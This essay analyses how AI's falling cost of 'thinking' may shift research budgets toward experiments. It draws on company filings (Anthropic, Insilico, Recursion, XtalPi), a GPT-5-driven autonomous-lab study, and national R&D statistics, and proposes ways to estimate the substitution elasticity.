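AI companies don't publish how much of their research computing goes to agents. Anthropic treats its computing as a single shared resource, and in its prospectus it groups the cost of its own use of Claude with training and research. If agents accounted for 10 per cent of the $5.93 billion in that category, counting that spending as thinking instead of experiments would lower the computing-based experimental share from 66 to 59 per cent. If they accounted for 30 per cent, the experimental share would fall to 46 per cent.

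AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very fast AI progress, predicts that a leading company that has automated its research will use 5 to 10 per cent of its computing to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. The experiments would use 3.5 to 7 times as much computing as the AI researchers' thinking. The forecasters expect experiments to limit research, so their prediction isn't evidence that experiments limit it.

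Agents already do much of the routine work. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of thinking, because an agent may write a long program where an engineer would have written a short one. The figures also don't show how many chips the agents used.

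Employees have not become cheaper, even though AI agents are cheap. Anthropic's staff costs rose 3.5-fold in a year, from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of hiring. The prospectus reports revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest twelve months and $1.4 million over the year before. Together with the revenue figures, this implies that the staff grew from about 1,800–2,100 people to 5,300. The cost per employee therefore rose by between a fifth and two fifths, to about $322,000 for the quarter. Stock made up nearly two thirds of staff costs in the latest quarter, so part of the increase probably reflects the sharp rise in the company's value.

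Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had also risen, by about 30 per cent in 2026. That is close to the rise in Anthropic's cost per employee, so the price of computing relative to human thinking may hardly have changed, although newer chips do more work in an hour. With so little change in relative prices, this year's budgets can't provide a usable estimate of σ for people and computing.

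It is unclear whether computing's share rose. Anthropic's computing spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its staff costs in the first half of 2025 were probably below $980 million, which is twice its staff costs in the following quarter. If they were below about $625 million, they grew faster than computing spending.

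The company also couldn't adjust its computing quickly. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, and says it has been short of computing throughout. Its computing bill in early 2026 therefore depends largely on what its managers expected in late 2024 and early 2025, before agents wrote most of its code.

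## Drug and materials companies built around AI, and automated laboratories

Some drug and materials companies adopted AI early to choose targets and design molecules. If AI shifts research money towards experiments by making thinking less expensive, their budgets should be among the first to change. But at Insilico Medicine, which developed the lung drug rentosertib, the share of research spending that went to outside laboratories and trial contractors fell from 69 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2025.

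This doesn't show that thinking and experiments are substitutes, because over the same years the company also hired more staff, finished an expensive trial and got bigger discounts from its contractors. Robots may make experiments cheaper still, which can hold the experimental share down even when σ is below 1.

### Insilico's research budget

Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) breaks research spending down into contractor fees, staff costs, stock-based pay and other costs. The company has published similar figures for other periods. The contractors run laboratory experiments and trials and manufacture the drugs, so their fees are a reasonable proxy for experimental input.

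| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 53.8 | 59.6 | 57.1 | 47.1 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Salaries and benefits | 16.0 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Stock-based pay and other costs | 8.4 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| **Total** | 78.2 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| Contractors' share | 69% | 61% | 62% | 58% | 59% | 50% |
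| Contractor spending per dollar of salaries | 3.36 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.72 |

The largest drop came in 2023, when salaries rose by more than two thirds as the company took on more drug projects. The drop in early 2026 is mostly due to stock-based pay, which rose from $0.5 million to $8.5 million after the company listed its shares. Excluding stock-based pay, contractors accounted for 59 per cent of spending in the first half of 2025 and 60 per cent in the first half of 2026.

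Insilico Medicine gives three reasons for the $10 million fall in contractor costs in 2025: more efficient use of resources on its own drugs, larger discounts from contractors, and the end of rentosertib's phase II trial. Only the first could mean that thinking replaced experiments, and it could equally mean that managers dropped weak projects. The discounts made experiments cheaper, which would also lower their share of the budget if thinking and experiments are complements.

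The inversion formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody outside the company knows how much the price of experiments or thinking changed. Contractor spending per dollar of salaries fell by 47 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That implies σ is about 1.9 if experiments became twice as expensive relative to thinking, and about 0.1 if they became half as expensive. A halving seems too large to come from contractor discounts alone.

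AI hardly appears in this budget. Computing has no line of its own, and "other costs" without stock-based pay came to $4.8 million in 2025, or 6 per cent of research spending, which also covers rent, utilities and depreciation. Most of the money for thinking still goes to people, including the developers who build and train the company's AI software. A company that builds its own AI may therefore spend heavily on thinking for years, even if designing each extra molecule costs almost nothing.

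The table excludes work for customers because the company records it as a cost of revenue. That cost, which covers contractors and staff, rose from $8.3 million in 2024 to $10.4 million in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to contractors, their share would still have fallen, from 65 to 63 per cent.

Insilico Medicine also reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from choosing a target to selecting a molecule for formal safety testing, compared with 4.5 years for traditional methods. For one obesity drug, this stage took 14 months, and chemists made and tested fewer than 200 molecules. If a conventional team would have needed many more, AI replaced some laboratory work in that project. But these are the company's own figures, and the successful projects may have been the easier ones.

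### Trials in a maturing pipeline

The share of a drug company's budget spent on experiments also rises as its drugs move into larger trials, whether or not it uses AI. Suppose a conventional company spends $20 million a year on staff and has five drugs in laboratory and animal testing. At the average costs in the 2024 Sertkaya study, that testing costs about $23 million a year, or 53 per cent of the budget. If one of the five is in phase III instead, the share rises to 70 per cent.

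Rentosertib cost Insilico $10.0 million in 2022 and $16.5 million in 2023, or 13 and 17 per cent of its research spending. In July 2026 the company started a phase III trial of the drug in China. If that trial adds $20 million a year to the 2025 contractor bill, the contractors' share will rise from 58 to 66 per cent. A conventional company with a drug at the same stage would see a similar rise, so only the difference between the two companies could be the shift towards experiments that AI is predicted to cause.

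Two other listed companies have increased their research spending much faster. Recursion is an American drug company with its own automated laboratories and large computers, and XtalPi, a Chinese company, designs drugs and materials and sells robotic laboratories. Recursion's figures come from edgar.tools, a site that tabulates company filings, and XtalPi's come from its *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

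| Research spending | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion ($ million) | 135 | 156 | 241 | 314 | 475 |
| XtalPi (million yuan) | 213 | 359 | 481 | 418 | 569 |

AI has clearly not let these companies spend less on research, but we can't tell from totals like these what the extra money bought. Quartr's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (RXRX) Q4 2025 earnings summary* attributes the 2025 figure to acquisitions and expanded operations. An acquisition brings in scientists, laboratories and unfinished trials together, so it can suddenly change the experimental share. Recursion also entered 2026 with five drugs in clinical programmes, according to Recursion (2026), so some of its spending is due to the stage those drugs have reached.

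Cost shares also depend on the accounting measure used. Recursion's research expense rose by 51 per cent in 2025, while its cash operating expense fell by about 35 per cent, to $399 million. The cash measure excludes about $324 million of the company's $723 million total operating costs. An analyst who took staff costs from one measure and laboratory costs from the other would get a meaningless share.

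### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The best-documented recent example is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

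Each round of the project went like this:

1. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, choosing from a list of ingredients with their prices.
2. A checking program rejected any design that broke the rules, such as one with too much liquid in a well. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the machines.
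4. Robots mixed the ingredients in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so more light means more protein.
5. Software converted the light readings into protein concentrations and sent them back to GPT-5, which interpreted them and designed the next batch.

A typical plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each.

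| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | The team added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a rival team's paper; the team improved the DNA and the bacterial extract |
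| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team selected designs with a scoring guide written by human experts |

The recipes add up to 28,008, slightly below the study's total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates. The best recipe made protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the rival team's record of $698. Slightly more than half the improvement came from a cheaper mixture and the rest from getting more protein out of each litre.

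It is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed to this. The largest jump came in round 3, when the model received better tools and the rival paper, and people improved two of the main ingredients at the same time. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the rival team's important ingredients before it saw the paper, so it did more than copy published work. The winning recipe is also less general than the headline result suggests. When the team tried another of its top recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

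People still wrote all the machine instructions that the designs plugged into, bought and prepared ingredients, loaded and unloaded the robots, and adjusted solutions that formed solid particles or couldn't be dispensed accurately by the machines. They also ran the final test by hand. The $422 figure comes from small tubes, in which the best recipe made about ten times as much protein per litre as in the robots' 384-well plates.

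### Where the time went

In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. A reaction takes less than a day, but the project completed only six rounds in six months. Rounds 3 to 5 took two months in total, so the process got faster. Each round still involved dozens of plates and often a change of ingredients or software, and this work took far longer than the reactions.

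Smith and colleagues report that when demand for the laboratory was high, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. As with telescope time, a shortage of experimental capacity can cause waiting without adding to recorded spending. Here the wait could also change the results, because the reactions had longer to run.

The study gives weak evidence on how well extra thinking replaces experiments. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to choose which ones to run. In rounds 3 and 4, the team chose at random from the designs that had passed the automatic check, and the results kept improving. Some of the top recipes had come from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores. Too much else changed between rounds for a fair comparison, but the extra thinking didn't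 noticeably reduce the number of experiments needed.

Better measurement can cut the price of a reliable result several times over, even if the price of filling a well stays the same. Early on, copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40 per cent on some plates, according to GPT-5. After the team changed several solutions, the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. The number of copies needed for a given precision rises with the square of the variation, so going from 40 to 17 per cent cuts that number by a factor of about 5.5.

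### The cost of an automated experiment

The ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about 2.6 cents with the best mixture. That mixture yields 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre costs about $1,280. Four copies of one recipe cost about 10 cents. All 480 plates held about 3.7 litres, which would cost roughly $6,000 at the price of the rival team's mixture. If the early recipes cost five times as much, the total would still be only about $31,000.

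Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology news site, quotes a co-author of the study, who also co-founded Ginkgo, as expecting more and more experiments to move to such laboratories. The claim about costs may hold for a busy laboratory, but it probably doesn't describe this project. Employing one person for six months at the average pay for R&D staff in American companies costs about $100,000. If plates and other disposables cost $50 per design on top of $13 for ingredients, materials would cost more than that salary only after about 1,600 designs, more than three times as many as the team ran. These figures don't include the cost of the robots.

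Automation costs least per experiment when a laboratory runs the same kind of experiment thousands of times, because the set-up cost hardly depends on the number of runs. Testing recipes for one protein suits it well. A project that needs a new method every week would incur the set-up cost with each new method.

XtalPi has gone further towards running experiments in large volumes. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports more than 300 automated workstations and over 50,000 measurements of chemical yield a month. One of the company's systems takes a goal in ordinary language, plans a set of reactions, schedules the robots, analyses the results and plans the next set. The company trains its models on records of more than 500,000 experiments, about 80 per cent of which failed.

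These failures could eventually let thinking replace some experiments, since a model that has learned which reactions don't work can skip them. So far, there is no sign of this in XtalPi's total research spending, which dipped in 2024 but has grown since, rising by 66 per cent to 368 million yuan in the first half of 2026. XtalPi also says that AI-generated research plans in general are not yet fully connected to real experiments. The company sells robotic laboratories, so it has an incentive to play this problem down, which makes the admission more credible than its claims of autonomy.

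### Cheaper experiments and the experimental share

Robots reduce only part of the cost of an experiment. Suppose one costs $10: $6 for a technician's time, $3 for materials and $1 for equipment. Robots cut the labour cost to 60 cents but raise the equipment cost to $2, so the experiment costs $5.60. If AI then finds a recipe that makes the materials 40 per cent cheaper, the cost falls to $4.40. That is a little less than half the original cost, even though the labour cost has fallen by nine tenths.

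If thinking becomes ten times cheaper at the same time, experiments become 4.4 times as expensive relative to thinking, rather than the ten times they would if their own price had stayed the same. In the imaginary enzyme laboratory, with an initial experimental share of 30 per cent and a σ of 0.5, the share then rises to 47 per cent instead of 58.

Larger savings on experiments can cancel or reverse the rise. In every row below, thinking becomes ten times cheaper and the experimental share starts at 30 per cent.

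| Price of experiments | Price relative to thinking | Share if σ is 0.5 | Share if σ is 1.5 | Research per dollar if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 times higher | 58% | 12% | 3.7 times as much |
| 3 times lower | 3.3 times higher | 44% | 19% | 6.4 times as much |
| 10 times lower | Unchanged | 30% | 30% | 10 times as much |
| 30 times lower | 3 times lower | 20% | 43% | 13 times as much |

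In the last row, experiments became cheaper relative to thinking, so the other row of the two-by-two table applies. A drop from 30 to about 20 per cent fits a σ of 0.5 if experiments became 30 times cheaper, and a σ of 1.5 if they became only three times cheaper. Anyone who tracked the price of AI but not of experiments would mistake the first case, in which thinking and experiments are complements, for substitution.

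Official accounts can make this worse because their measure of the experimental share counts equipment and materials but not hands-on labour. Suppose a laboratory spends $40,000 a year on thinking, $40,000 on technicians and $20,000 on materials. Its true experimental share is 60 per cent, but the measured share is 20 per cent. If robots costing $10,000 a year replace all the technicians, both shares become 43 per cent. The accounts then appear to show a shift towards experiments, even though automation has made experiments cheaper and reduced their share of the budget.

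Once thinking is cheap, a laboratory with a low σ gains more from cheaper experiments than from even cheaper thinking. In the first row of the table, the laboratory gets 3.7 times as much research per dollar as before. That rises to 5.5 times if thinking becomes another three times cheaper, and to 6.4 times if experiments become three times cheaper instead. Companies with plenty of cheap AI therefore have a good reason to buy robots.

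## How to monitor the shift as AI spreads

Insilico's accounts show how its research spending changed, but not how much cheaper thinking or experiments became. Estimating σ requires records of both spending and prices for the same kind of work over several years. Most of these figures exist, but they become available late and are rarely comparable.

The shift could be large enough to see. If AI made all the thinking in American company research ten times cheaper and the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5, the measured equipment and materials share would rise from 13 to about 32 per cent. More cautious assumptions give 17 to 20 per cent. Share prices, accounting rules and the mix of industries can each move the share by a percentage point or more, so a small rise over a year or two would be little evidence of the shift.

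### A procedure for one field

1. Choose a field in which most laboratories do similar work, such as antibody discovery, and follow the same organisations throughout.
2. Divide their research spending into thinking that AI can do, hands-on labour, and equipment and materials. Put thinking that AI can't yet do in a separate remainder. AI subscriptions and computing for AI agents belong with the thinking.
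3. Find a price for a finished piece of work in each group, such as one usable data analysis, one prepared plate of samples or one measurement.
4. Record spending and prices for the same dates, several years apart.
5. Divide spending on experiments (hands-on labour, equipment and materials) by spending on thinking that AI can do. Put the change in this ratio and the change in relative price into the inversion formula.
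6. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest believable prices, and publish the whole range.

Suppose a group of antibody laboratories spends $40 million on thinking that AI can do, $20 million on hands-on labour, $25 million on equipment and materials, and $15 million on everything else. Four years later, the figures are $25 million, $22 million, $33 million and $15 million. Spending on experiments (hands-on labour, equipment and materials) has risen from 1.13 to 2.2 times spending on thinking that AI can do.

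The laboratories' best guess is that this thinking became eight times cheaper and experiments 1.5 times cheaper, so experiments became 5.3 times as expensive relative to thinking, and σ is 0.60. But thinking may have become four to fifteen times cheaper, and the price of experiments may have fallen by as much as half or not at all. Across those ranges, the relative price of experiments rose to between 2 and 15 times its old level, and σ is between 0.03 and 0.75.

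That range is wide, but all of it is below 1, because the relative price rose in every case.

### A projection from the 2023 figures

In its 2023 survey of American companies, NCSES recorded $83.1 billion of spending on equipment and materials, out of a total of $635.5 billion. The simplest projection is to treat the other $552.4 billion as spending on thinking, and assume that the price of thinking falls to a tenth while the price of equipment and materials stays the same. The ratio of spending on equipment and materials to spending on thinking starts at 0.150. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the ratio rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.16, to 0.476. Equipment and materials would then make up 32 per cent of total spending.

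This overstates what AI can do, because the $552.4 billion includes technicians' pay, administration and thinking that people may go on doing themselves. The middle column below therefore shows the result if AI cuts prices to a tenth for only half of all research spending, other prices stay the same, and σ is the same between any two kinds of spending. Out of every $100, $13.1 initially goes to equipment and materials, $50 to work that AI makes cheaper and $36.9 to other work. With a σ of 0.5, the proportions become 13.1 to 15.8 to 36.9, which raises the share of equipment and materials from 13.1 to 20 per cent.

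The last column makes the same assumptions but counts technicians as experimental input, at the average pay of R&D staff.

| σ | Equipment and materials, all other spending exposed to AI | Equipment and materials, half of all spending exposed | Equipment, materials and technicians, half of all spending exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 share | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 17% | 34% |
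| 1 | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 6% | 12% |

A single σ is a strong assumption, because AI will probably replace the remaining office work more easily than it replaces equipment. If σ were 1 between the exposed half and the other work, and 0.5 between all of that work and equipment and materials, the measured share would reach 23 per cent instead of 20.

If the tenfold fall in price took five years, the middle column with a σ of 0.7 would mean a rise of less than one percentage point a year. That rise would be hard to tell from noise in the annual figures for several years.

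The number of tasks exposed to AI also affects the calculation when inferring σ from the measured share. The table shows the σ that a measured share of 20 per cent would imply for three different falls in the price of the exposed work.

| Exposed work becomes | σ if all other spending is exposed | σ if half of all spending is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times cheaper | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 10 times cheaper | 0.78 | 0.49 |
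| 20 times cheaper | 0.83 | 0.61 |

An analyst who assumes AI has made all thinking cheaper, when it has affected only half of the budget, will estimate σ too close to 1. Step 2 avoids this by comparing experiments only with the thinking that AI can do.

### What an hour of AI thinking costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The price per token is easy to look up but a poor measure of the price of thinking, because a newer model may use more tokens for the same task, or may be the first to do it properly.

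A better method is to keep a fixed set of research tasks and repeat them with new models every year. The price of a task is everything the laboratory spends to get one usable result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Suppose an analysis takes a scientist six hours at $100 an hour, or $600. An AI system charges $2 for an attempt, a scientist needs half an hour to check it, and 60 per cent of attempts are good enough. Each usable analysis then costs $52/0.6, or about $87, so thinking has become about seven times cheaper. If the AI company cuts its price to 20 cents, the cost falls only to $84. Raising the success rate to 90 per cent as well would help far more, bringing the cost down to $56.

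Payment records are another way to estimate the price. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked spending by thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025 using data from Ramp, the business payments company where he works. He compared what they paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. To separate the effect of AI from other trends, he checked whether firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT came out changed their spending more than firms that hadn't.

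Firms that had relied most on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. The next group spent 30 cents more. If AI did the same work as the freelancers, it cost 3% to 30% as much. Stevens estimates that AI was 20 to 25 times cheaper for the first group, but 3 cents on the dollar implies 33 times. The changes in budget shares he reports for this group (AI up 0.8 percentage points, freelancers down 15) imply about 5 cents, or 19 times.

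The projection depends heavily on the difference between the two groups. If all other spending is exposed and σ is 0.5, the equipment and materials share would rise to about 21 per cent after a 3.3-fold fall in the price of thinking, and to 46 per cent after a 33-fold fall.

Several things suggest the true price of AI work is higher than 3 cents on the dollar. Stevens couldn't see payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for their models, or the pay of employees who set up AI systems and check their output. Some firms may have dropped the freelance work or given it to their own staff. The firms that relied on freelancers most were also spending unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The figure also comes from freelance work such as logos and blog posts, not research tasks.

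The payment data also seem to give mixed evidence on whether cheaper thinking reduces total spending on it. Firms that had relied most on freelancers saved nearly the whole dollar when they replaced them with AI. But across all the firms in the data, combined spending on freelancers and AI rose from 0.66 per cent of total spending in late 2021 to 2.99 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Most of that AI spending can't have replaced freelancers, because they had never cost that much. It bought new work, replaced employees, or went into products that the firms sell. A laboratory that bought AI in the same way could spend more on thinking, which would lower its experimental share.

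### Factor shares and rental prices

National accounts have the same problem for the whole economy. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how far AI has spread by the share of income that goes to AI capital (software, data and computing) and by how fast the rental price of that capital falls. They connect the two measures with the same spending rule that applies to research budgets.

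Their σ measures how well AI replaces labour, but the question here is how well thinking of any kind replaces data. AI could take over nearly all of the analysts' work, with a σ well above 1, even if neither AI nor analysts could replace a clinical trial. A growing AI share of the thinking budget therefore gives no information about whether thinking and experiments are complements.

The rental price is useful for laboratories that run AI on their own machines and never receive a bill for it. It is the yearly cost of owning a machine, calculated by multiplying the machine's price by the sum of three rates: the return the money could earn elsewhere, wear, and the fall in price of an equally good replacement. (The draft subtracts the last rate, but its definitions require adding it.) A $10,000 server with a return of 8 per cent, wear of 20 per cent and a price fall of 30 per cent costs $5,800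 a year. More than half of that comes from the falling price of new servers, which a laboratory could easily forget to count.

Bontadini and colleagues warn that official price indexes miss much of the improvement in AI. If a model's price per token falls by 20 per cent and each token does 50 per cent more useful work, the price of useful work has fallen by 47 per cent. They also point out that the accounts treat a rented AI system as a running cost, so capital used through cloud subscriptions is not recorded as capital. Since a few companies make most of the investment in advanced AI, a σ estimated from national totals may mostly describe those companies.

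The draft's trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years, but its estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less dramatic. According to the draft, this is consistent with firms not yet having reorganised their work, and with AI often improving tasks that aren't holding back output. Experiments could be one of the tasks that hold back research, though the draft doesn't test this.

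### Sources and their delays

No single source covers both spending and prices.

| Source | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US business survey, by type of cost | 21 months for 2023 | Technicians' pay, AI services and rented computing as separate items |
| OECD and Eurostat series by type of cost | About one to two years | Most of the detail within running costs, including AI services |
| OECD tracker of 60 large companies | Under five months | Everything except total research spending |
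| Company filings | Weeks to months | The split between people, AI and experiments, in most cases |
| Instrument makers' sales | Weeks to months | Who bought the instruments, and how much they use them |
| Contract laboratory prices | Almost none | Work that companies do themselves, and private discounts |
| Queues for facilities | Almost none | Spending, and the quality of the proposals |

The first row is the most detailed source and the least certain to continue. The US government's data catalogue dates *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey 2023* to 30 September 2025, and NCSES scheduled its next release for 29 October 2026. SSTI reports a total of $765 billion for 2024. In *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey*, the Census Bureau had asked for permission to run the survey unchanged until 2026. Its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*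 page now lists the survey as discontinued after the 2024 survey year, so the 2024 figures are the last of their kind. The survey's questions have moved to the Annual Business Survey.

The move could break the series. The Annual Business Survey already covers research in companies with fewer than ten employees, and NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* divides their spending into only six types, without separate lines for leases, stock-based pay or purchased services. If larger companies now get the same short list, analysts will no longer be able to separate out spending on leases. With that list, the 2023 equipment and materials share would have been 11.4 per cent instead of 13.1. If companies also left stock-based pay out of the total, the share would coincidentally return to 13.1 per cent. NCSES could measure the break by asking a few hundred large companies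 to answer both sets of questions for one year.

European figures count capital spending in the year of purchase, so they reflect new equipment sooner than American figures, which record depreciation instead, but one large purchase can distort a small country's total. In Romania, capital spending rose from 9.1 to 11.9 per cent of all research spending between 2024 and 2025, according to Capital's *România a cheltuit peste 10 miliarde de lei pentru cercetare în 2025*. American companies' equipment and materials share has not changed that much over any recent five-year period. However, the Romanian figure includes buildings, and nothing suggests that AI caused the increase.

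The faster sources work best in combination. Contract laboratories should sell more tests whether cheap thinking has made laboratories want more experiments or robots have made experiments cheaper, so sales figures alone can't distinguish the two. Prices should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

### False signals

Stock-based pay is the easiest source of false signals to remove. If it had been half as large in 2023 because stock prices had fallen, the equipment and materials share would have been 14.0 per cent instead of 13.1, even with the same people and machines. Analysts should publish the share with and without stock-based pay, since neither version is clearly right.

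Accounting choices can have a similar effect. A company that decides its servers will last six years instead of four cuts their yearly depreciation by a third, even though it still uses the same servers. Capital spending is a useful check because it doesn't depend on such estimates. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that capital spending for research in 2023 was $8.2 billion in pharmaceuticals and $7.8 billion in the information industry. If depreciation falls while this spending keeps rising, the cause is probably the accounting.

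Tax law can change both the price of research and what companies label as research. From 2022 to 2024, American companies had to spread their tax deductions for domestic research costs over five years, and a 2025 law let them go back to deducting the costs immediately. At a tax rate of 21 per cent and an 8 per cent cost of capital, the delay raised the after-tax cost of a researcher by 4 or 5 per cent, which is small compared with a tenfold fall in the price of thinking. The effect on labels may be larger, because companies have more reason to call spending research when the tax rules favour it.

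Shifts in spending between industries are harder to notice, and they are happening quickly. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports the OECD's figures for 60 of the world's largest research spenders. In the first half of 2026, real research spending rose by 23 per cent in software and computer services but by only 2 per cent in life sciences. Two industries might start with equal research budgets, with one spending 5 per cent on equipment and materials and the other 15 per cent. If the first budget grows by 23 per cent a year and the second by 2, their combined share falls from 10 to 7.8 per cent in five years, although neither industry has changed how it does research. Calculating the change within each industry, then averaging the changes using the starting budgets as weights, removes this effect.

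German data show how easily a downturn could be mistaken for AI replacing researchers. Stifterverband's *Ausgaben für Forschung und Entwicklung der Wirtschaft stagnieren* reports that companies' spending on their own research rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025 while research staff fell by 1.2 per cent. But research staff fell by 5.8 per cent in the car industry, where sales and profits were falling, and rose by 0.6 per cent in the information and communication industry, which is probably among the first to use AI.

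When AI is subsidised, the experimental share depends on which price is used. Suppose a laboratory spends $60,000 on experiments, $30,000 on staff and $10,000 on AI that costs its provider $30,000 to run. The experimental share is 60 per cent at the price the laboratory pays and 50 per cent at the full cost. Estimates of σ should use the price the laboratory pays, because that is the price it responds to. Forecasts should use the full cost, since the discount may end. Under a flat monthly subscription, another hour of AI work costs the laboratory nothing up to the usage limit, so the average price is higher than the one that guides its decisions.

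Fixed grant rules hide the shift. If a funder sets the equipment budget in advance, the amounts researchers request are more informative than the amounts they receive, as are transfers between budget lines where the funder allows them. Budget cuts can look like the shift when equipment costs are hard to reduce. According to IT-Online, government research budgets in the United States fell by 7.8 per cent in 2025. If a laboratory with a $1 million budget and $300,000 of unavoidable equipment costs lost the same percentage, its equipment share would rise from 30 to 32.5 per cent.

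The last false signal is slow adjustment, which can push the estimate of σ up or down. If a laboratory that spends $300,000 on experiments and $700,000 on staff buys $50,000 of AI services but keeps all its staff, its experimental share falls from 30 to 28.6 per cent, and thinking and experiments look like substitutes. If it later lets staff leave without replacing them but hasn't yet found new uses for cheaper thinking, the share jumps and σ looks close to zero. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI's effect on cost shares to lag in a similar way while firms reorganise. Calculating σ over one, three and five years would show whether the estimate is still changing.

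### New reporting lines

The most useful new line item would separate computing for AI agents from computing for experiments, because total spending on the two can rise while the experimental share falls.

Companies could label each computing job when it starts. A job would count as thinking when a model plans, writes code or interprets results for the researchers, and as experimental when it trains or tests the system under study. Some jobs would do both, for example when researchers are testing an agent's performance as it does this work. It would be better to put these in a third category and show how much they affect the totals than to guess how to divide them.

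American companies already report how much of their research is about AI. NCSES put the total at $62.4 billion in 2023, although more than half of that is an estimate for missing answers. The figure classifies research by its subject, not by whether it uses AI, so a drug company that uses AI to design molecules may report nothing, while a company that employs hundreds of people to improve a chatbot reports all their salaries.

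A separate line for purchased AI services would fill that gap. These services can now fall under "other purchased services" and "all other costs", which together came to $98 billion in 2023, more than spending on all equipment and materials. Splitting salaries between researchers and technicians would also help, and should require little extra reporting because companies already report how many of each they employ. The split would replace the assumption that hands-on labour adds 6 to 13 percentage points to the experimental share.

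Spending data alone don't show the price of experiments, so laboratories would also have to report how many they ran and their typical size, in patients, samples or chip-hours. Few companies would willingly publish this, because competitors could learn what they are working on. A statistical agency could collect the numbers in confidence and publish only industry averages, as it already does with salaries.
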